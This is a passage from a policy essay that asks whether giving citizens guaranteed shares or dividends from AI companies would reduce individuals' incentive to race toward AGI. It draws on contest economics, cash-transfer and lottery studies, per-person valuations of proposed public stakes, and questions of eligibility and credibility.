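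Individuals would probably respond much less than these labs. A lab in the model slows down because it bears a third of the danger its own speed creates, but one employee who quits hardly changes the danger.

### Shares that people receive before AGI

The timing of a share matters too. *Which Inequality?* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2010) studies contests in which people start with different endowments, such as ability or inherited wealth, and decide how much of these to spend on competing. Rewards are assigned by rank, with the best performer receiving the best one. If the rewards become more equal, people in the lower and middle ranks try less hard, because doing better gains them less. But they try harder if the endowments become more equal, because their rivals are easier to overtake.

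A dividend that begins after AGI makes rewards more equal, whereas shares that people can sell now narrow the gap in endowments, the resources they have to compete with. An office worker with no savings could sell her shares and live on the money while she trained for a job at an AI company or started one of her own. Universal basic capital might therefore intensify the race in its early years, even if it calmed people who had already secured a place. Shares that nobody could sell or borrow against until after AGI would avoid most of this effect because people couldn't use them to compete.

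The comparison is imperfect because Hopkins and Kornienko leave luck out of their contest, whereas much of the personal race consists of guessing which company will succeed. If people think the outcome is mostly luck, making their starting positions more equal gives them less reason to try harder.

### Whether abundance makes greed pointless

A more hopeful argument is that AI could create so much wealth that fighting over it would be foolish. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk by the engineer Eric Drexler, described futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

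Suppose two countries each own half of all resources and have logarithmic utility. If resources grow by 50% and the countries divide them equally, each has 1.5 times as much as before, and its utility rises by 0.41. If one country takes 90%, it has 2.7 times as much as before and its utility rises by 0.99, more than twice as much, while the other is left with less than a third of what it had.

If resources grow a thousandfold, an equal division gives each country 1,000 times as much as before, a gain of 6.9 on a natural log scale. If one country took 90%, it would have 1,800 times as much, a gain of 7.5, and the other would still be 200 times richer than before. Drexler argues that the extra gain is so small compared with what both countries can have that neither should risk a conflict to get it.

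But the extra utility from taking 90% is about 0.59 in both cases. Under logarithmic utility, abundance leaves the reward for greed unchanged and increases what greed puts at risk. Suppose a conflict would wipe out all the growth for both countries. With 50% growth, taking 90% is a good bet unless it has more than a 59% chance of causing a conflict. With thousandfold growth, an 8% chance is enough to make it a bad bet.

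In a note to his 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that logarithmic utility values every doubling equally, but says real people would be far more eager to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. This is surely true of most people looking ahead from their present position. But he adds that they must face the whole expansion as something close to a single decision. Someone in the personal race for ten years makes many smaller decisions, and by the time she has $100 million, she may be used to it and want to double it again.

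The risk of conflict also restrains countries much more than individuals. A country that tries to take 90% of the world's resources can expect others to resist. An engineer who joins an AI company doesn't provoke that kind of conflict, so she risks little of the coming abundance by racing for a larger part of it.

Drexler hopes to reassure the rich as well, by ending poverty while preserving everyone's relative wealth. Billionaires would build starships, and the world's poorest would have only orbital spacecraft. This might persuade billionaires to support the plan, but it would be less comforting to someone who fears the permanent underclass. She is racing because she expects whoever is on top when AGI arrives to stay there, and the plan would ensure that they do.

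In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn favour, as Forethought does, an agreement to share the gains made while nobody knows who will build superintelligence. They also think that growth makes generosity easier. If the economy became 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and provide excellent health care. They argue that in a world that rich, whether the winners give anything matters more than whether they give 1% or 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

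This would be an excellent floor by today's standards, but the gap above it could still be large. Suppose the other 95% of the world's income went to 1% of its people. Each of them would receive about $76 million a year, or 1,900 times the floor. For someone with logarithmic utility, raising her chance of joining them by 5 percentage points would be worth about 0.38, slightly more than racing was worth in the first example, which had no floor. Whether she would still race depends on whether she values extra money as logarithmic utility implies or would be content with a comfortable life.

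### Position, power and very long lives

Some things stay scarce no matter how rich the world becomes. In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods, because getting one depends on a person's position relative to others. A town may have only one house with the best view of the bay. If everyone who wants it becomes a hundred times richer, the price rises about a hundredfold and the same family still buys it.

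People may want a high position for its own sake, as in the economist Robert Frank's 1985 model of status. But Hopkins and Kornienko stress that people may also want the things a high position brings, such as a good job, a place at a prestigious university or an attractive spouse. AI could make some of these things less scarce, and a guaranteed share would help only with those whose supply can grow with spending. If every child had an excellent tutor, parents who wanted a good education for their children would care less about a famous university, but parents who wanted the university's name would care just as much.

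Status might be less scarce than wealth rankings suggest, since people can admire one another for different reasons. Astral Codex Ten's essay about moons mentions St Veronica, whom Christians still honour for handing Jesus a cloth on the way to his crucifixion, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. The essay argues that there will be so many future historians that almost anyone alive today could become famous. This gives people something to hope for besides a moon 20% bigger than their neighbours'. The argument would be more persuasive to a racer who wants to be remembered than to one who wants to be richer than her university friends next year.

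Power divides in a similar way, into control over one's own life and control over other people. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, not even their own. Governments could protect this first kind of power for everyone at once by guaranteeing basic rights. But one person can gain power over others only if somebody else loses some independence, and Drexler concedes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that abundance does not solve this.

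Some people race for power to protect themselves. Drexler observed in his talk that people object to others' wealth and security partly because those who have them tend to use them at everyone else's expense. People who fear this might want to be rich so that nobody can push them around. A monthly payment would not reassure them much if those they feared could stop it. Voting shares might reassure them more, and so might courts that they expected to keep working.

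The critics of the AI Futures Project's Plan A expect people with more resources to live almost proportionally longer. For someone who valued each extra year equally, the table's linear column would apply, and a floor of 100 would reduce the gain from racing by only a tenth. Narrowing the gap would then be more effective than guaranteeing a floor, for example through the inalienable shares of space the critics suggest.

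Few people seem to value each additional year of life as much as the last. Someone who did would trade a guaranteed 100 million years for a coin toss between 300 million years and immediate death, because the coin toss averages 150 million. Most people would refuse, which suggests that additional years also become less valuable, though perhaps more slowly than additional mansions. Most people also give little weight to rewards millions of years away. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this could change if people expected extremely long lives, since they might then live to enjoy those rewards.

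The hope of a longer life can also make people want AGI sooner, whatever share they expect. A man of 80 may think that only AI can cure him in time. Even a generous promise of wealth after AGI would not persuade him to accept a delay, because the wealth is worth nothing to him if he dies first.

### Which motives a share can reach

A guaranteed share does the most for people who are afraid of having nothing. This fear may be more common among well-paid racers than might be expected from their salaries. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year but has a mortgage and expects her wages to fall to zero in three years may be as frightened as someone who earns much less. To feel safe, she would need only enough guaranteed income to live in a place she likes, not a winner's income. The size of the guarantee and whether she believed it would matter more to her than how much the winners keep.

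People who race out of ambition are harder to deter. Suppose an engineer hopes to make $100 million by racing and would have $1 million if she stayed out. A levy that halved her prize would remove about half the attraction of racing if her utility were linear, but only 15% if it were logarithmic. A levy would have to take almost everything above a certain amount to discourage someone who simply wants to be very rich, and no current proposal does this.

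A guaranteed share does even less to lower the gain from racing for people who want status or influence. Giving everyone money leaves their ranking unchanged, and making wealth more equal could even encourage people who want to climb, because a smaller fortune would then move them ahead of more people. If citizens' shares carried votes, those votes could limit how much power the winners gain over others. This would reduce the prize itself for anyone who wants that power, which a cash payment cannot do.

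A guaranteed share works mainly by reducing fear, so it would also change who stays in the race. The people most likely to drop out are those who never wanted to race, including employees with doubts about safety who joined an AI company mainly for financial security. Those who want great wealth or power would stay and face fewer rivals, so the race might involve fewer people but no more caution.

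## Do people with guaranteed income or assets strive less?

If a guaranteed share calms people who are afraid, it should change what they do. A researcher could test this by promising randomly chosen engineering students different AI dividends and seeing which jobs they took. No such experiment has come to light, nor has any survey asking AI workers or students how a guaranteed share would affect their plans. The most direct evidence about their motives comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at leading AI labs off the record. Qureshi's summary of her work describes several motives, including fear of a permanent underclass, optimism about humanity's future, and a belief that technology follows its own course. The interviews can't show how common the fear is or what would relieve it.

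The closest evidence comes from people who received money for reasons unrelated to AI. Money can change their behaviour in three ways, which people tend to conflate when they argue about the race. Recipients may work less because they need wages less, take more risks because failure would no longer ruin them, or worry less about the future. Working less slows the race only if people give up hours they would have spent competing. Worrying less should ease the race, but taking more risks could intensify it.

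Four studies are especially useful. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial by the research group OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to fund. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) examines Alaska's dividend. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues) follows Swedish lottery players. *A Long-Term Experiment on Child Development Accounts* (Huang, Beverly and colleagues, 2021) describes SEED for Oklahoma Kids, a trial of savings accounts for newborns.

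| Study | People | Money | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt and colleagues | 3,000 adults under 41 with low or modest incomes in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | Random assignment to $50 a month instead |
| Jones and Marinescu | The population of Alaska | A permanent yearly dividend, about $3,900 for an average family | A weighted average of other states |
| Cesarini and colleagues | About 201,000 Swedish lottery players | Mostly small prizes, but almost 1,500 of $140,000 or more | Similar players who won less or nothing |
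| Huang and colleagues | 2,704 children born in Oklahoma in 2007 | $1,000 in a college savings account | Random assignment to no such account |

### Slightly shorter working weeks

The OpenResearch payments equaled about 40% of recipients' average household income, yet recipients worked only one or two hours a week less than the comparison group. They were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, each earned about $1,800 a year less, or roughly 5%, which is about 16 cents for every dollar received. Their partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Recipients spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else.

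These estimates are unusually reliable, because 96% of participants answered the last main survey and Vivalt and colleagues could check many of the answers against employers' records. The money didn't turn recipients against work; if anything, they came to value it more and to think worse of people who did not work.

Only about a fifth of the participants had a bachelor's degree, and those participants seem not to have reduced their wage earnings at all. However, participants from better-off households cut back more than those from poorer ones, and Vivalt and colleagues note the same pattern among American lottery winners. A software engineer has both a degree and a high income, so these exploratory results give conflicting predictions about how she would respond.

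Alaska's dividend is much smaller, but everybody receives it and it has no end date, as would be the case under most plans for broad ownership. Because no group of Alaskans goes without it, Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a weighted average of other states that had closely resembled it before the dividend began in 1982. In their main estimate, the dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people who would otherwise not have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

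Individual Alaskans may still have wanted to work less. Jones and Marinescu calculate from the Swedish lottery results that the dividend alone should have lowered employment by 1.7 percentage points, while the extra spending in local businesses should have raised it by 1.0. Feinberg and Kuehn did find that people worked less, using differences in the payment between years and between families of different sizes, but their method cannot detect jobs that the spending creates across the state. After AGI, that spending might create few jobs, because a restaurant with more customers could buy another robot instead of hiring a cook.

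In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on people's willingness to work, 21% thought the effect was positive and 16% negative. They also cite a study of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive a permanent dividend from casino profits. The study found that this dividend, which is closer to owning part of a company, had no effect on how much members worked.

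The lottery study covers larger sums. People who buy many tickets win more often and may differ from other people, so Cesarini and colleagues compared winners only with players who had the same chance of winning the same prize. Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than a decade. Someone who won a million kronor, about $140,000, earned roughly $1,500 less a year. The drop was similar across ages and education levels. If the same ratio held, an engineer who received $1 million in AI shares would earn about $11,000 less a year, which is less than 4% of a $300,000 salary.

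None of these payments came close to replacing a professional's salary. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked people to imagine one that did. The survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported it. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share was about the same among high and low earners.

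Jacobs also grouped workers by what they valued most about their jobs. The 17% who cared most about status would quit for the least money, typically 60% of their salary, compared with 70% for people who worked mainly for money. Adjusting for income, occupation and other characteristics shrank this difference to about two percentage points. The groups differed far more in what they would do next. In the money group, 79% would turn to leisure or travel, whereas 55% of the status group would start a business or look for another job. People don't always do what they predict in surveys, but these answers suggest that a guaranteed income might let ambitious people leave their present jobs without ending their ambition.

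### Bolder plans but few new businesses

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial became more willing to take financial risks, both in what they told researchers and in choices between gambles with real payoffs. They also showed more interest in starting a business, but were not significantly more likely to start one. The businesses they started were small, such as T-shirt printing or a vending machine in an apartment block.

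These results don't rule out an effect on the race. They are compatible with an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points in the share of people starting businesses, and the effect seemed to grow over time, narrowly missing statistical significance in the third year. Vivalt and colleagues point out that few people want to found a company. Far fewer might found an AI company, and a trial with 1,000 recipients could easily include none of them.

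The Swedish winners showed no sign of taking more risks in their careers. They were no more likely to change employer, industry or occupation, and their income from self-employment fell. Cesarini and colleagues note that several earlier studies found instead that windfalls led more people to work for themselves. One possible explanation is that Sweden's welfare state already protects people whose businesses fail, so a prize adds little protection. Another is that winners who were already self-employed worked less.

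Guaranteed income or assets can also help someone leave the race by giving her time to find work she prefers. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' spells without work lasted an average of 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently but seem to have sent fewer applications, which might mean they had become choosier.

Vivalt and colleagues asked about pay, benefits, stability, treatment by managers and much else, and found no improvement in the overall quality of recipients' jobs. They could rule out an average wage increase of more than 60 cents an hour. An engineer has more good alternatives than most people in the trial had, so the freedom a guaranteed income provides might be worth more to her.

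### Relief that fades

Recipients of the OpenResearch payments reported greater well-being in the first year. Most of the improvement was gone by the second year, and by the end they were no happier than the comparison group. Companion studies found that early improvements in stress, mental health and people's view of their own finances faded in the same way. People may have grown used to the money. If so, the case for broad ownership would be weaker, because a share that reassures people for only a year would have to arrive very shortly before AGI to calm the end of the race.

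But the trial is a weak test of lasting security, because recipients knew when the payments would stop and spent nearly everything they received. On the best estimate, they finished with about $1,000 more net debt than the comparison group, so the programme left them with no extra savings. Lottery winners keep their prizes, and Vivalt and colleagues cite work by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini that found lasting gains in winners' well-being. This fits the view that owning an asset reassures people more than a temporary income does. However, the prizes were often much larger than the trial payments, which could explain the difference just as well.

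SEED for Oklahoma Kids tested a small asset that families could not spend right away. The state opened a $1,000 college savings account for each of 1,358 randomly chosen babies, and 1,346 others served as a comparison group. The researchers later added a few hundred dollars to some of the accounts. They also offered parents $100 to open an account of their own and, for four years, matched deposits by poorer families. By the end of 2019, parents had opened their own accounts for 18% of the children in the programme and 4% of the others. Families in the programme saved more, but this may be due more to the matching payments than to the free account.

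Huang and colleagues surveyed the parents when the children were about 12. Among parents in the programme, 25% expected their child to complete graduate school, compared with 22% of the others, though nearly 80% of each group expected at least a two-year college degree. Parents in the programme were also more likely to have taken steps to prepare for the cost of education (32% versus 26%). They reported slightly fewer crying spells, and their children were less likely to feel worthless. Having an asset seems to have made these families a little less distressed and, if anything, more ambitious.

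The survey evidence is fragile. The pandemic interrupted the interviews, so Huang and colleagues analysed only the 707 parents, out of 1,799, who had answered before April 2020. Parents in the programme did better than the comparison group on 14 of 93 questions about attitudes and behaviour, when chance would produce about five. Huang and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Three of the 14 questions asked whether parents had heard of this kind of account, had one or received statements for one, and the programme itself had sent families statements and leaflets. The other 11 are still more than twice the number expected by chance.

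Later results are weaker. *The Long-Term Impacts of Child Development Accounts on Parental Educational Expectations* (Sun, Huang and Sherraden, 2025) found no statistically significant difference in parents' educational expectations in the full sample, although parents in the programme had still prepared more for college. The difference in children's behaviour problems, which mostly reflected anxiety, was not significant in the full sample either. *Wealth Building and Child Development* (Huang, Sherraden and colleagues, 2026) reports that children in the programme had an average of $5,025 in college savings by the end of 2024, nearly three times as much as the others. Its findings on hope and anxiety again favour the programme, but they are not significant by the usual standard and come from the parents interviewed before the pandemic.

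The children have begun to use the money. *Early postsecondary use of assets in SEED OK* (Huang, Clancy and colleagues, 2026), published in April, is the first account of the payments. The College Investor reports that the average payment was $2,330 and that 43% of payments went to trade schools and two-year colleges. These figures cover only children who had the accounts, so they cannot show whether the accounts led more of them to continue their education.

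### Why people racing AGI might respond differently

The adults in these studies had no reason to think their labour would soon be worthless. A recipient in Dallas could take six months off and expect to find another job at a similar wage. Someone who expects AGI in three years may feel she has only three years left to earn anything, which is a reason to keep working hard whatever she has been promised. But a guaranteed income would also be more valuable to her, because it would replace wages she expected to lose.

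Jacobs offers a hint about which consideration is stronger. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would quit for a slightly smaller guaranteed income. The amount fell by two to four percent of their salary for each standard deviation of concern. But as Jacobs acknowledges, pessimistic people might both expect automation and settle for less, so worry about AI may not be the cause. The income in the survey would also start immediately, whereas most of the money from an AI dividend might arrive only after AGI.

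Broad ownership can slow the personal race only if people change their behaviour before most of the money arrives. We can learn little about this from cash that recipients can already spend. The Oklahoma accounts are a closer test, because parents made plans for money that their children could not use for many years. But that money was already in the account, and quarterly statements showed how much it had grown. A government's promise to share future AI profits would give people much less basis for planning.

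The payments also did not reduce the rewards for success. They came from non-profits, a state's oil fund or a lottery, and a recipient who founded a successful company could keep as much of the profit as anyone else. These studies therefore test the effect of giving people more money to fall back on, but provide no evidence about a levy that also narrows the gap between winners and everyone else by taking half of the winners' shares.

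Few participants resembled the professionals who are supposedly racing. The OpenResearch payments were $12,000 a year, which is 4% of what an engineer on $300,000 earns. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 40%, and the same increase for that engineer would take $120,000 a year.

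## How large the share would be, and who would receive it

No current proposal would pay anyone close to $120,000 a year. In June 2026, President Trump told reporters that a public stake in AI companies would "make 'em rich". According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), supporters in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. At recent prices, 1% stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth about $95 per American.

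### From trillions to dollars per person

Each person's share is the value of the companies times the public's stake, divided by the number of recipients. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a fund paid out 5% of its value every year, as the Sanders fund would, each person would receive about $7 a year.

Under Altman's idea, every leading AI company would give up 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Anthropic listed its shares that month and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day, at $97.17 a share (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). At the early December price of $110 a share, it would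 be worth about $1.98 trillion. Five per cent of both companies would then be worth about $161 billion, or $475 per American.

The Sanders fund would be far larger because it would take half of each company and also cover chipmakers and robot manufacturers. Its $7 trillion, estimated in June, comes to about $20,600 per American, and a 5% payout to about $1,030 a year. OpenAI's higher valuation since then would add almost $200 billion, but the other companies' prices have also changed, so the table keeps the June estimate. The table shows each American's share of the capital, with a year's payment at 5% in brackets.

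| Public stake | At recent prices | If AI shares rise tenfold | If AI shares fall by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company worth $1 trillion | $147 ($7) | $1,470 ($74) | $29 ($1.50) |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $475 ($24) | $4,750 ($240) | $95 ($5) |
| Sanders fund of $7 trillion | $20,600 ($1,030) | $206,000 ($10,300) | $4,120 ($206) |

The value of each person's share could change a lot within days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week before December 1. If the public had owned 5% of the company, each American's part would have risen from $217 to $291 that week.

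The annual cheques could also be much smaller than 5% of the fund. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that Alaska's fund holds $91 billion and is paying residents $1,200 each in 2026. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so the fund holds about $123,000 per person, six times as much as the Sanders fund would hold for each American. The payment is about 1% of that amount because the fund also supports the state budget. If Congress divided the Sanders money in the same way, each American would get about $200 a year.

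### What the money could change

The US government's poverty guideline for 2025 was $15,650 for a person living alone and $32,150 for a family of four. A living income is higher than these amounts in most American cities. The Sanders dividend would cover about 7% of the guideline for one person and 13% for a family of four. It would help a cleaner with a month's rent, but it would not let her stop working or make her much less afraid of losing her wages.

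If AI shares rose tenfold, the single person would have two-thirds of the guideline and the family would be well above it. The dividend could then reassure people whose main fear is destitution, especially those who share a home. But the companies covered by the bill would be worth $140 trillion, almost five times what the United States produced in 2024.

For the engineer on $300,000, today's dividend of $1,030 is about a third of 1% of her salary. The tenfold dividend would be less than 4%, though it would matter more if she lost her salary. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old AI researcher about $250 million over four years. One year of that pay equals the Sanders dividends of about 60,000 Americans. Very few people get such offers, but those who do may have an unusual influence on how fast AI advances. They would hardly notice the dividend, so only the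 levy on their companies could affect their plans.

If AI shares rose, the racers' fortunes would multiply along with the citizens' part of the fund. A public stake would therefore add most to the least that any citizen has when the gap between citizens and racers is widest.

### When AI profits could pay for a basic income

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with a payment of $12,000 a year for every American adult and asked how productive AI would have to be for its profits to cover the cost without new taxes. The payments would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need $62 trillion to cover them, nearly nine times the size of the Sanders fund.

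Nayebi's main condition is:

public share × (1 − costs) × automated capital's share of GDP ≥ payment's share of GDP

Automated capital means all the machines and software that do automated tasks, not only those of AI companies. The public share is the part of this capital's income that the government receives, through ownership or tax. Costs are the part of that income spent on running, training and overseeing the systems.

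Nayebi sets the public share at 14.5%, close to the effective US corporate tax rate, and uses an estimate of OpenAI's profit margin to put costs at about 60% of revenue. He keeps the share of tasks that are automated fixed at 42% and assumes that AI creates no new jobs, which he regards as the worst case.

AI enters the model as a number, γ, which measures how productive automation is compared with automation before AI. When γ is 1, AI adds nothing, and the formulas give automated capital about 14% of GDP. This share grows roughly with γ to the power of 1.5, so a doubling of productivity lifts it to about 40%. Solving the condition for γ gives

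γ = (0.11 / (0.145 × 0.4 × 0.14))^0.66 ≈ 5.6

This is the basis of Nayebi's main result, that AI could fund the payment once it made automation five to six times as productive. If productivity doubled every year, AI would reach that level by about 2028. If it doubled every two, five or ten years, the dates would be 2031, 2038 and 2052.

These figures cannot all be right. If the government receives 14.5% of the income and spends 60% of that on costs, it keeps 5.8% of the income. Even if automated capital earned the entire GDP, the government would have 5.8% of GDP to give away, about half of what the payment costs. At Nayebi's threshold, automated capital would have to earn 190% of GDP. That share reaches 100% when γ is about 3.6, and the formula allows it to keep rising.

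The condition is sound, and it is more useful when the public share is larger. With costs at 60%, the government needs at least 27.5% of automated capital's income. If the public share is one-third, which Nayebi also considers, the threshold falls to about 3, and automated capital would have to earn 83% of GDP. If the share is one-half, it would have to earn 55%. A one-half share is a much larger claim than the Sanders levy, because it covers half of all automated capital in the country, whoever owns it.

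The dates are even less certain than the threshold, because nobody knows how quickly γ is growing. Nayebi mentions three possible guides: the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, the performance of AI chips has doubled about every 2.3 years, and a calculation from how well language models predict text gives a doubling time of about nine years. None of these measures economy-wide productivity. If the public share were one-third and γ doubled every five years, the payment would become affordable in about 2034.

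Nayebi also finds that competition delays the payment. A monopoly charges high prices and makes large profits for the government to share, while rival firms undercut one another and earn less. Most of the delay appears as the market goes from one firm to between three and five. People would benefit from cheaper AI but wait longer for their dividend.

### Payments now and payments after AGI

People in the personal race are making decisions in 2026, so a payment that begins in 2034 would have to influence them eight years before it arrives. A paralegal who expects AI to take her job by 2031, for example, could receive from the same $7 trillion fund either the dividend of $1,030 a year starting now, an account of her own with $20,600 in AI shares, or a promise of $10,300 a year once AI shares have risen tenfold.

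The yearly dividend would help with her bills now. By 2031 she would have received about $5,000 and probably spent it, so her protection after that would depend on what the fund pays then. The dividend would also be hard to start soon. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the AI companies kept making no profit, he replied, "We will see what happens" (Munis, 2026, *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). OpenAI was still losing money in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes.

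The account would hold a vested share, which would belong to her even before she could sell it. If AI shares rose tenfold by 2031, she would have $206,000, enough for almost seven years at $30,000 a year. If they fell by 80%, she would have about $4,000 but would probably still have her job. She could check the balance whenever she worried about the future. Axios notes that Anthropic has argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which sound closest to this idea.

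AI companies use vesting to keep their staff, since an employee who leaves early loses her unvested shares. A citizen's share could make leaving easier if it vested no matter where she worked. An engineer with doubts about her company's safety record could resign and keep her citizen's share. At $20,600, it would not replace the company shares she left behind, but it might cover her expenses for a few months while she looked for another job.

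The promise would cost the government nothing at first, but it is also the hardest for the paralegal to plan around. If she discounts the future by 10% a year, a payment of $10,300 in 2034 is worth about $4,800 to her now. If she also thinks the trigger has only a one-in-four chance of being reached by then, the payment is worth about $1,200. She might reasonably value it more because, like insurance, it would pay out when she most needed it. But she could lose her job to AI in 2031, and AI shares might not reach the trigger until 2034, or might rise ninefold and never reach it.

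The vested share looks best of the three for calming the race, because it exists before AGI and is worth most afterwards. But people who lose their jobs before they can sell their shares would also need a cash payment.

### The same fund for 8.2 billion people

All these sums would go to Americans, who make up about one in 24 of the world's people. If $7 trillion were divided among all 8.2 billion people, each share would be about $854, and a 5% payout would be $43 a year. An American would receive that instead of $1,030. The same $43 would cover at least two weeks' spending for someone living on the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day.

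Sanders's own reasoning points towards the larger group, because his moral claim rests on the work that AI companies used for training, and most of the people who produced it were not American. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes including this group through a Global AI Commons Fund, which would pay an unconditional dividend and spend the rest of its money on retraining, local economies and public services.

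The fund could draw on six sources:

- a levy of 10% to 15% on an AI company's revenue above $1 billion
- a tax on AI chips or data centres
- royalties for training data
- contributions from companies that replace workers with AI
- shares in AI companies
- a tax on the extra profits that AI brings to companies such as Google and Amazon

Equal Right names no sum per person, but recent figures allow a rough estimate for the revenue levy. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, the two companies would take in $108 billion a year and owe $10.6 billion to $15.9 billion, or $1.30 to $1.90 for each person on Earth. Equal Right expects the levy to raise hundreds of billions a year as the industry grows, but even $300 billion would come to $37 each.

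A revenue levy has the advantage over shares of bringing in cash while the companies are still making losses. But it would increase those losses, so the companies would have to raise prices, borrow more or build less.

The harder problem is who would collect the money and send it abroad. Equal Right says the dividend could go to citizens at the "state, national or even global level", without settling who would qualify. It cites Alaska and the Marshall Islands as proof that such payments work, but both pay people within their own borders. If each country taxed AI sales to its own residents, rich countries would collect most of the money and would still have to agree to share it. In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported a fund holding half of the AI companies' stock. Fewer might support it if sharing the money worldwide cut their own payment from $1,030 to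 $43.

A company can give shares to a trust without waiting for governments to agree, and the trust can name beneficiaries anywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched a trust of this kind that would benefit every living person. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, now works on the wider problem of sharing AI's gains, and its Windfall Policy Atlas catalogues policies that governments could use. The organisation does research and gives advice, but it does not appear to hold AI shares for anyone or to have promised anyone a payment.

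If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave such a trust 5% of their shares, everyone on Earth would have about $20 of capital and an income of about $1 a year. The trust would have to find 8.2 billion people and make sure that nobody collected twice. World, a project Altman co-founded, scans irises to check that each account belongs to a different person. Sending someone a dollar could easily cost more than a dollar, so equal payments to everyone make little sense until the fund is much larger. Until then, the money would do more good if it went only to the poorest. Some economists put the cost of lifting everyone out of extreme poverty below $300 billion, which is less than the $350 billion the Sanders fund would pay out each year.

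### A race for residence

A national share gives people abroad a reason to become citizens. At $1,030 a year the reason is weak, since anyone who can move to the United States already gains far more from higher wages. It would be much stronger if the dividend grew to $10,300 a year while wages fell towards zero. If the dividend were on the scale of Plan A's $1.6 million per person, citizenship would be worth more than most jobs at an AI company.

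The rules on who qualifies would matter a great deal, and they are still vague. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes payments to "everyone in America", while OpenAI, as quoted in the U.S. Senate summary of the bill, proposed a stake for "every citizen". Excluding the roughly 25 million residents who are not citizens would raise everyone else's dividend by only about $80 a year.

Newcomers would cost existing members very little at first. If a million people arrived, each American's part of the Sanders fund would shrink by about $60 and the dividend by $3 a year. Today immigrants also work and pay taxes, which can more than offset such a loss. Once AI did most of the work, newcomers would still have a claim on the fund but would contribute little, so voters would have a stronger financial reason to keep them out. People who foresaw this would want to arrive before the rules tightened.

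A waiting period would discourage people from moving just before a payment. Alaska first planned to pay residents more for each year they had lived there since it became a state in 1959, but the Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982. Congress could instead limit the fund to people who were members on a certain date and their children. This would end the race for residence after that date, but announcing the date in advance would cause a rush before it.

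An American fund would also give outsiders more reason to join the original race. An engineer in Lagos would get nothing from it, so she would feel no safer. A job at an AI company in San Francisco would offer her shares, a salary and perhaps a route to US residence, which the fund would make more valuable. Sharing the same fund among everyone on Earth would remove this extra motive, but each person would receive only one twenty-fourth as much.

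## Would the promise be believed and kept?

An engineer deciding in 2026 whether to join an AI company has to act on whether she expects to receive a share promised for the 2030s. If nobody believed the promise, people would race anyway, even if the government later kept it and made them richer after AGI. If people believed the promise and the government broke it, fewer would race, but those who stayed out would not get the share they had counted on.

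In the earlier example, a woman with logarithmic utility ends up with either 1,000 units of wealth or 1, and a guaranteed floor of 100 lowers her gain from racing from 0.35 to 0.12. If she sees only a 20% chance that the government will pay, the gain falls only to 0.30, a cut of about 13% instead of two-thirds. If the job's drawbacks lower her utility by 0.2, she still takes it, and she would have to be at least 63% sure of the floor to turn it down.

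Doubt matters so much because she is cautious. A 20% chance of 100 units and an 80% chance of 1 unit average about 21 units, but she would be just as happy with 2.5 units for certain. Doubling the promised floor to 200 would raise that 2.5 only to 2.9, while doubling her confidence to 40% would raise it to 6.3. Making the promise more believable would therefore calm her more than making it more generous.

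### Promises made under threat

A government or company can make a promise sincerely and later have no reason to keep it. Economists call this the commitment problem. It helps explain why bad institutions last, so the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) made it central to its account of why Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson won that year's economics prize.

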